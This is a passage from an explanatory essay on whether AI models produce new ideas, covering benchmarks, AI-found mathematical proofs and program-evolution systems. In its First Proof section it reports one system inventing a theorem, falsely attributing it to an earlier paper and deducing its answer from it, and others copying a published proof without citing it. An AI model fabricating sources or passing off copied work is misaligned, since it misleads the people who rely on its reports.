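| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
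| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

The GPT figures use a different move notation from the other two, but the pattern is the same in both notations. Claude's last figure is somewhat inflated because 200 of its 500 answers hit a length limit. Without those answers, it would be 54.3%.

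Familiarity clearly helped the models that answered quickly. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned to apply the rules robustly, and suggest that written reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has memorized. GPT-5's results do not fit that suggestion well. With moderate reasoning, it made no illegal moves in the intermediate positions, none of which were in the database, and its illegal-move rate in the unfamiliar positions fell from 65% to 12.4%.

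The unfamiliar positions were also harder for a reason unrelated to memory. The player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must address the threat to the king, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. In unfamiliar positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning played an illegal move 21.9% of the time when in check and 0.9% of the time when not. Most of its remaining failures were therefore failures to respond to a check. When the researchers excluded positions with a check, the other models still played illegal moves more often as positions became less familiar, but the increase was smaller.

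GPT-5's moves also got worse. With moderate reasoning, it lost the equivalent of about an eighth of a pawn per move in familiar positions and three pawns in unfamiliar ones, counting an illegal move as a loss of ten pawns. It used about five times as many tokens on the unfamiliar positions. The study did not test any model at its highest reasoning setting, and all the models predate the current generation.

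### People and unfamiliar problems

People also do worse when a problem looks unfamiliar. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which cards they would have to turn over to check a rule. Hardly anyone chose correctly when the rule was about letters and numbers, but nearly three-quarters did when a rule with the same logical form was about the legal drinking age. Irrelevant numbers mislead people too. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of the children gave a number, usually by adding the two they had been given.

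Chess players show the effect as well. Experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. They still seem to know the rules, though. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to detect checks on a board where either the usual symbols or unfamiliar letters stood for the pieces. The letters slowed them down, but both experts and novices made mistakes less than 1% of the time. No one has tested people on the study's own random positions.

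A fall in score therefore shows that a model relies partly on familiarity, but not that it has no general method, just as the card experiment does not show that students cannot reason. The model's score after the change is more informative, as is whether that score improves with more time. An adult who is slow in base 9 can usually get the sum right with pencil and paper, whereas GPT-4 often failed even when it wrote out its steps. GPT-5's chess results show that this difference had narrowed by 2025 but had not disappeared.

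### Research problems with unpublished answers

An altered problem is still close to a known one. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released a harder test, *First Proof*, made up of ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers, each in about five pages or less, but had never posted or presented them. The test does not cover choosing questions or developing new theories, which they consider among the most important parts of mathematics.

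The group did not formally grade the first attempts. In *Our First Proof submissions*, OpenAI (2026) judged that at least five of its internal model's ten proofs were probably correct, and withdrew its earlier confidence in another. The results depended partly on human help, because staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts.

The organisers ran the second test themselves, without human help for the systems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, reported that at least one of four systems solved seven of ten new problems, according to expert referees who did not know which system had written which proof. The proofs show both how much the systems took from the literature and where they went beyond it:

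- One problem resembled a problem its author had already solved in print. Three systems adapted the published proof, sometimes line by line, and two of them never cited it.
- For a problem about random processes, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one, and the referees called it novel.
- No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem. One invented a theorem equivalent to the statement it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper, and deduced the answer from it.

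The third test took place in October. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil, a system that calls several models many times and checks their work, solved nine of ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system using Claude Opus 5.5 solved three and declined to answer five, when wrong answers could lose marks. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining the results into one success rate because the organisers changed both the problems and the scoring between tests.

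The best result in physics comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 50 unpublished calculations that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run programs, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. The one problem it missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

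These answers were new, but experts had often created the problems by taking a calculation from a recent paper and changing the conditions. One problem moved a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, and two weaker models wrongly used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 similarly used starting values from a paper it had found instead of those in the question. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 problems without web search, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models have memorized much of the physics literature.

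The copying claim cannot explain these results. The shallow recombination claim also explains them poorly, because a model had to derive new equations, solve them numerically and keep a long chain of steps consistent. The coverage claim still fits many of the physics problems if "close" includes adapting a recent paper to new conditions. That definition is generous, since much ordinary research would also count as close. Chandra and colleagues could not entirely rule out leaks, because some of the experts had used AI while preparing their solutions.

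### Puzzles designed to be new

Chollet designed ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, to be solvable without knowledge of any literature. After o3 did well on the original puzzles, a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. The leading models at first scored under 5% on it, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. The puzzles used for scoring are hidden, but developers can practise on public ones in the same format, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better general reasoning and how much from practice.

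ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games. A player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Pleiss and colleagues note that the leading models scored below 1% at release. The score depends on how efficiently a player acts compared with people, so a model can score badly even on a game it eventually works out. Those models also predate GPT-6 Astra, so the figure shows only how models first performed on this test.

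### Easy questions and inconsistent answers

A model can do an expert's calculation and then miscount the mugs in a picture. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam from questions like the mug-counting one. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, kept only those that at least one model had failed, and checked that at least three out of four people could answer one question from each group. They then asked how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts at a group, four for each question.

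The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt, but got all 16 attempts right for only 86% of groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got all 16 right for only 70% of groups. It did so for 92.4%, so its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions.

The pattern of failures suggests that the models usually had the ability they needed. In most groups where one of the 12 best models failed, it had trouble with only one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question whose details had changed, or accepted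 a false premise. People made this kind of mistake too. When the researchers asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score for getting all 16 attempts right rose from 55% to 98% on arithmetic and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Reasoning at length can supply missing steps in a calculation but cannot easily correct a misread picture.

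The strong and weak results are therefore less contradictory than they look. GPT-6 Astra was right on 98% of the physics calculations and on 96.8% of single attempts at the easy questions. The physics test ran only once, so nobody knows how consistent the model's answers would be over 16 attempts, and people's consistency is also unknown. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, even though the researchers had selected questions that models got wrong and most people got right. The models are unusual in that they tended to do worse on the types of question that people found easier.

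Familiarity still affects how likely the strongest models are to solve a problem, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on what they can solve. Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published results, yet some of the systems' proofs used arguments that the human authors had not. Problems that mathematicians have already solved in a few pages are a weaker test of how far models can go beyond familiar work. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* ran a controlled test of five models on 68 open problems left by Erdős, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other models solved none, in the same year that AI solved several famous open problems.

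## Mathematical results that no one had found before

The First Proof questions all had human proofs before the models tried them. Open problems are a stricter test, but it is hard to know that a problem is really open. In October 2025, some OpenAI researchers announced breakthroughs by GPT-5 on problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of the company, posted that it had found solutions to ten of them. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash, and Weil's post is now gone. Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as open, but Bloom explained that this meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved them.

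This was a useful literature search, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could solve the problems. The mistake was discovered within days. Later results are more convincing when specialists have looked for an earlier solution and found none.

### Erdős's grid

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. With unit spacing, points in a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

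Erdős noticed that a finer grid can have more pairs of points at distance 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives the example of a grid with a spacing of 1/5, where a point well inside the grid has 12 neighbours at distance 1. Four are five steps away along the grid lines, and eight are three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A 16 × 16 grid has 480 pairs at distance 1 when the spacing is 1, and 976 when it is 1/5. At a spacing of 1/√65, each point could have 16 such neighbours, but more of them fall outside the grid, and the total drops to 912.

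With the best spacing for each size of grid, the number of unit distances grows roughly as

*n*^(1 + C/log log *n*)

where C is a constant. The second term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the total grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement could do much better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3, which left plenty of room for him to be wrong.

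The grid is easier to generalize if each point stands for a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers are the Gaussian integers, and the squared distance of *a* + *bi* from zero is *a*² + *b*². Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Taking one factor from each pair gives numbers whose squared distance is 65:

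(2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*

(2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*

The 16 neighbours come from two choices for each of two primes and four rotations by multiples of a right angle (2 × 2 × 4). Including the prime 17 doubles the number to 32, but the neighbours are then about 33 grid steps away instead of 8, so the grid has to be much larger. This is why Erdős's gain is so small.

### A tower of number systems

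Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, called number fields. The Gaussian integers have degree 2 because two whole numbers specify each of them. In a suitable system of degree 2*f*, one ordinary prime can split into *f* pairs of factors, which gives *f* separate choices.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which nine mathematicians checked and commented on. If a construction can use each pair of factors in *k* + 1 ways, there are (*k* + 1)^*f* combinations. Many of these do not correspond to actual numbers, because ordinary factorization can break down in larger systems. The combinations fall into a limited number of classes, however, so at least one class must contain a large share of them. Comparing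 the members of that class produces actual numbers of size 1, and adding one of these to a point moves it by exactly one unit. The number of available steps is at least

(*k* + 1)^*f* / *r*^(2*f*)

For most sequences of number systems, *r* would increase with the degree and cancel the gain. But in some infinite towers of number systems, *r* stays below a fixed limit, so a large enough *k* makes the choices outweigh the losses at every level.

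A number in one of these systems has a position in each of *f* planes. The proof collects the numbers whose positions all lie within a fixed distance of a chosen centre, then keeps only their positions in one plane. In the systems it uses, a number of size 1 in one plane has size 1 in all of them, so a unit step in the chosen plane is also a unit step in the others. This gives at most B^*f* points and at least A^*f*/2 unit distances, where A is larger than B and neither depends on *f*. As *f* grows, the exponent therefore stays above 1 by a fixed amount, which Erdős thought impossible.

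In the simplified proof, that amount is about 6 × 10^−38. The mathematician Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised it to 0.014. Even then, the extra factor *n*^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until there are about 10^71 points. Understanding AI shows a similar pattern of 1,345 points with 5,916 unit distances, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points. Testing small arrangements would therefore not have suggested that the conjecture was false.

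### How much of the disproof was new

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature, as Alon and colleagues document:

- **The towers.** Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that suitable infinite towers exist. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had since built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the proof needs.
- **The sorting step.** Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument about combinations that fall into the same class. They needed one number from it, whereas the new proof needs many.
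- **The use of towers for geometry.** Other mathematicians had used them to build codes and dense packings of spheres, though in spaces of many dimensions and not on a plane.

The nine mathematicians call the two lemmas that join these parts the key novelty and describe letting the degree grow without limit as a new ingredient. The model's version was more complicated than necessary because it used many primes, and Sawin noticed that one is enough. Its paper also did not cite some closely related work.

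Bloom thought that people had missed the construction because a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions:

1. spend significant time on the problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had repeatedly said he believed it;
3. expect enough from other number fields to explore them at length;
4. know enough about towers of number fields to recognize that existing theory could finish the job.

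If one in ten good mathematicians met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. On this account, the model succeeded through patience and breadth of knowledge. Melanie Matchett Wood similarly believed that the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one, but she added that nobody had a particular reason to ask them.

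Arul Shankar wrote that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". He said the proof changed Erdős's approach twice, first by varying the number system instead of the primes and then by letting that system's degree grow. Number theorists often make the first change, but the second is much less common. In its chain of thought, the model tried many ideas quickly, mostly in search of a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea.

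Sawin's explanation of the difficulty supports Shankar. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose another fixed number system and use more primes, but every such system gives the same leading growth as the original grid. Someone who tried a few would have no reason to think the choice mattered or to try a sequence of them. The idea was still within human reach. Jacob Tsimerman had worked briefly on a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but he found the prospect "very scary" and did not pursue it.

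Bloom explained why people had not found the construction, and Shankar explained what it took to find it, so both can be right. The disproof refutes the claim that AI models can't produce new ideas only if it counts as a new idea to use a known kind of construction where nobody had thought it would work. Mathematicians often call that an idea, but a critic who reserves the word for new tools or concepts can reasonably disagree.

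### Measuring difficulty in hints

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist whose group at Cambridge studies automatic theorem proving, suggested a measure that could make such disagreements more precise. It is the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. A rough formula for the difficulty is

2^*k* + *t*

where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the expert needs to complete the proof with their help. The first term allows for the fact that an expert with no hints could try every possible series of *k* bits. There are about a thousand series of ten bits and a billion of 30, so a proof that needs long hints is very hard to find by trial and error.

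Gowers thought that surprising hints should count for more. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit to write down, since the alternative is "look for a proof". But to an expert who gave a counterexample only a 5% chance, it would count as log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. For the unit distance problem, the next hint would be to generalize Erdős's construction. The third, which Sawin suggested, would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime factors small. More hints might be needed, but Gowers guessed that they would be fairly short in total.

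He also guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would need a much longer series, because it brought several unexpected tools into geometry. When he first heard the news, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because a proof would probably have taken a major new idea.

A result from GPT-5.5, a model already available to the public, gives some support to his estimate. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma got the model to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. The internal model needed no hint, but it succeeded only about half the time with the most computing power OpenAI tested.

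Nobody can yet calculate the measure, and people can choose good hints only once they know the proof, which makes the proof look easier to find than it was. The measure is still better than asking whether an idea was "really" new, because it lets people test the no-new-ideas claim by estimating how much guidance an expert would need. Gowers expected the answer to change, with AI soon solving many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

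### A small counterexample and hundreds of proofs

The next famous result was another counterexample, this one to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported that an AI model had settled it on 19 July. The conjecture concerns maps that turn several numbers into equally many new ones using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map found with Claude that meets this condition but that no map of the same kind can undo.

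Anyone can check this counterexample quickly. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the hard part seems to have been finding it among an enormous number of possible maps. Under Gowers's formula, even a map that took only 100 bits to write down would be one of about 10^30 candidates, so a simple answer can still be hard to find. Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force could have found it. But Alpöge had not yet published the prompts or the model's working, so outsiders could not tell whether the model used a new idea or a very efficient search. Gowers had also expected AI to find counterexamples more easily than proofs, so this result was a weak test of his forecast.

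OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts on over 370 results, was a much stronger case. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had already said in September that a model whose training began on 28 August had settled the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and more than 100 other long-standing problems. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), the company withdrew three of the October manuscripts and patched 14 the day after the release because of a sign error. OpenAI also warned in the release that results without a computer-checked proof might have problems.

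One of the results with such a proof was the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If every rule can be satisfied at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing one value and following the links. The conjecture is that without this guarantee, no efficient method can in general even distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from one in which only 1% can, unless a large class of famously hard problems turns out to be easy.

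Proofs in this field usually rely on an error-correcting code, which encodes a proposed solution so redundantly that a checker can detect most false solutions by reading a few symbols. The choice of code largely determines how strong the result can be. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the first reactions of Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction and unlike either of the two codes specialists would have expected.

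The model's code is the clearest evidence in the release against the claim that AI models can't produce new ideas. A hint such as "use a different code" would be short, but a description of a code no expert knew could be long. Moshkovitz wrote on the first night about a paper she found almost unreadable, so further study may reveal a precedent for the code. She also suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. If it does, the problem needs a shorter series of hints than OpenAI's proof suggests, though the model's code would still be new.

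People were making progress on the problem too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that the mathematician Dor Minzer, who had worked on related problems for seven years, heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Three days later, he and two graduate students hurried out their own 95-page paper, which used a new code they had invented to prove a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. The model is unlikely to have taken its proof from this paper, because the rumours came first. The comparison also shows that leading specialists regarded this kind of step, inventing a code, as progress.

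Some of the other results contradicted what experts expected. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable source of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Most experts thought it couldn't, but the model proved that it could. A system that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training data would have tried to prove the opposite.

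Further results followed within weeks. On 26 October OpenAI announced proofs of the local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP are different, a result that specialists had sought since the 1970s. The problem is an algebraic analogue of whether P equals NP. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes both proofs as a difficult "compression" step followed by diagonalization, a nineteenth-century method. Neither proof used the elaborate theory that mathematicians had developed for a closely related question.

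### The Riemann hypothesis

The hardest test of Gowers's forecast came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. It implies that the number of primes up to *n* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*n*. Aaronson noted that AI had already proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line, whereas mathematicians had previously shown only that they lie within 1/2.

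Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of Alpöge's account. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of a method by the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement about equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree *D* and each solution is a zero of multiplicity *m*, then the number of solutions *N* satisfies

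*N* × *m* ≤ *D*

A polynomial of degree 1,000 allows up to 1,000 solutions if its zeros have multiplicity 1, but at most 50 if they have multiplicity 20, so higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit. Mathematicians usually establish multiplicity with derivatives. For example, (*x* − 3)² has a double zero at 3 because both it and its derivative are zero there. This method is hard to apply to ordinary primes because whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

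Alpöge had been working with Claude in a simpler setting, where they found two quite different ideas that could work together. He says one of them was already "new and shocking". He then guided the work to a corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. This used a theta lift, an established operation that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The lift could imitate one unit of multiplicity, and repeating it would imitate more.

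For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts, which means 1,000 lifts when X is a million and a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge said this suggestion was the line that would most astonish other mathematicians, and that there were tens of such moments. It resembles the model's step in the unit distance problem, because both arguments work by letting something that people would more naturally keep fixed grow without limit.

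His timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI's release included an argument that he recognized as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, and ends on 16 November. His work therefore started partly from another AI result. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recompiled all 175,187 files and confirmed the proof with a second, independently written checker. Anthropic staff and Claude then rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, and that version passed six checkers.

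After AI's earlier successes, people could still suspect that it was solving famous problems that happened to be easy. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied that people had named solving the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more than any other problem, as a warning sign of powerful AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035. Gowers was right in this respect, since nobody had thought the problem was easy.

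It is less clear whether the proof needed a new idea. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. In March, Tao had said that such a problem would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The proof seems to fit the second description better. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a guide to the early reactions, cites Tao's first impression that the proof draws on several large branches of number theory.

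### How much the mathematician contributed

The most direct objection to crediting Claude is that Alpöge steered it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" on 22 November but argued that current AI could not have produced it alone. He pointed out that an exceptional mathematician had shaped the work over months, and that the project relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics that people had built over many years. Other fields have nothing comparable, and Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that AI would make more progress where computers can check the answers.

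Alpöge's account confirms that his guidance mattered. An earlier attempt by Anthropic also supports Marcus. In August, the company's researchers asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American reports that the staff did little more than encourage Claude, which tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 copies of itself to check its work. It produced a new result about the zeros but no proof, and the mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from there to the full hypothesis. Anthropic described the result as extending mathematicians' existing ideas. The November work probably used a stronger model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Alpöge's guidance. But it suggests that choosing a promising direction was an important part of the work.

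Yet human guidance doesn't show that Claude supplied only known steps. Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain and many other surprising choices, and says that it "far outpaced" him near the end. His account calls for some caution because he works for the company that makes Claude, but he also had an interest in claiming more of the credit himself.

Other results had much less human input. The unit distance disproof came from a single attempt by the model, and people improved only the writing. Torres cites Quanta Magazine as saying that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the first deterministic linear-time method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the least total weight. The problem had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes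 them as saying that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, with little intellectual help from them. These cases count against Marcus if his point is that AI always needs a brilliant mathematician to lead it.

Marcus's point about Lean is weaker as an explanation of where the ideas came from, since neither Lean nor mathlib would supply the idea of a chain of √X lifts. He also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof. But he wrote this two days after the release, when nobody had read the whole proof, so it was hardly evidence that there were none.

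Marcus and Zador compare the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining huge numbers of moves. Claude's 650 failed ideas in August do suggest that trying many approaches is part of its strength. But a chess program chooses from a short list of legal moves. There is no such list for a mathematician who is stuck, so a model has to come up with worthwhile things to try before it can search through them.

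### Proof without understanding

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to the word "proof". They argue that people should be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it. An intelligible proof also gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they can in principle check it themselves. By this standard, millions of lines that nobody has followed do not serve the purpose of a proof, even if every step is correct.

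Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, seemed to share part of this worry when he said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The second version of Rubinstein's readable guide, written with three AI systems, runs to 265 pages but still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Marcus and others repeated Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for the written version, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this a joke and that the true figure is about 60,000.

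The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage argues in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it. He was answering Brian Conrad, who had called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof its author did not fully understand. Persiflage thought it would make no sense to throw the proof away, and that people could now start working to understand it. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book, and takes it off the shelf. He later agreed with a reader that this wording wrongly suggested Alpöge had no active part.

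De Toffoli and Duede's concern about trust is harder to answer. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat Rubinstein's checks, but they have to trust the software. Several independently written checkers are unlikely to share an error. A separate risk is that when an AI translates a written argument into Lean, the two may not match. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because Alpöge published no written argument that the code could fail to match.

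Their objection is about what mathematicians want from a proof. It does not support the view that models only reproduce their training data, because an unreadable proof can still be full of new ideas. The objection also does not apply to every AI result. The nine mathematicians understood the unit distance disproof well enough to present it in a few pages, and Shankar called it a very "human" proof.

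### What is left of the four claims

Copying cannot explain these results, because no one has found an earlier proof that a model could have copied. A possible exception is a 940-page human draft on the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, but it was unpublished and took a completely different approach, and readers reported problems in it within hours. Shallow recombination cannot explain the results either. A model that only spliced fragments might produce a convincing page of mathematics, but it would have no way to make thousands of dependent steps fit together so exactly that a computer could verify them.

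Defending the coverage claim by calling the unit distance construction close to Erdős's grid would require "close" to include a step that experts did not complete in 80 years. For unique games, it would have to include a problem that the leading specialists had been unable to solve since 2002. Defined that broadly, the claim would no longer predict what models cannot do. The weaker claim that models do better when existing methods supply most of the solution remains plausible. The famous results are a selection, and most attempts on hard problems still fail, as the low success rates on Adamczewski and Bloom's open Erdős problems illustrate.

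Only the no-new-ideas claim can still be defended in roughly its original form, and it is no longer a safe assumption. The unit distance disproof and the VP and VNP proofs relied heavily on known methods, and it is too early to say what is new in the Riemann proof. The unique games code is the best candidate for a counterexample, since an expert who knew the existing codes recognized nothing like it. A defender could say it isn't a new idea because codes and recursive constructions are both old, but Minzer's new code also consists of old parts in that sense. If neither code counts as a new idea, the claim becomes the remix claim, which is equally true of people.

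## Results in science and algorithm design

Most questions in science can't be checked by a computer, as a proof can, and don't have definite answers, as GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations did. Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard to find and hard to verify. Even a successful experiment doesn't show that the idea behind it was new. Algorithm design is easier to judge, because a program can measure how well a proposed algorithm works.

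### Improving programs by selection

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2023, combined a language model with an automatic scorer. A person supplies a simple program that solves a problem badly and a second program that scores solutions. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It shows the model some of the best programs so far and asks for a better one.
2. It runs the new program and scores the result.
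3. It discards programs that fail and stores the good ones for later prompts.

One problem given to FunSearch was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, so that no three lie on a line (lines wrap round at the edges). The model rewrote only the part of the program that decides which point to add next. The largest set previously found had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

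AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses stronger models and can revise whole programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares it to natural selection, in which the model supplies variation and the scorer determines what survives.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method that uses 48 multiplications to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) whose entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

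The saving grows with matrix size because a program can repeatedly divide a large matrix into blocks. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices it does so five times, and (48/49)^5 is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Extra additions may cancel this gain in practice.

Shmuel Winograd published a method in the 1960s that also needs only 48 multiplications, but it assumes that *xy* equals *yx*. That is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so the method can't be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't need the assumption, and it was the first improvement on Strassen's 49 multiplications for complex matrices in 56 years. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out the formulas.

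### How much credit the model deserves

DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaEvolve an ordinary numerical program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent. The language model improved that program through 15 successive changes, and the improved program, rather than the model itself, found the method with 48 multiplications.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Results got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and when they used only a small model, so both selection and the quality of the suggestions contributed.

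Selection achieves little if the suggestions are random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token changes, so a random search would almost never find a useful one. A language model narrows the search to changes a programmer might try. Each change may be ordinary, but a system that keeps only the helpful ones can end up with a program unlike any in the training data. This could happen even if the shallow recombination claim were true of every suggestion.

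*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. The most common kind of change only adjusted numbers in a program. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score but were much rarer. About 30% of the lines the models added had been deleted earlier in the same run.

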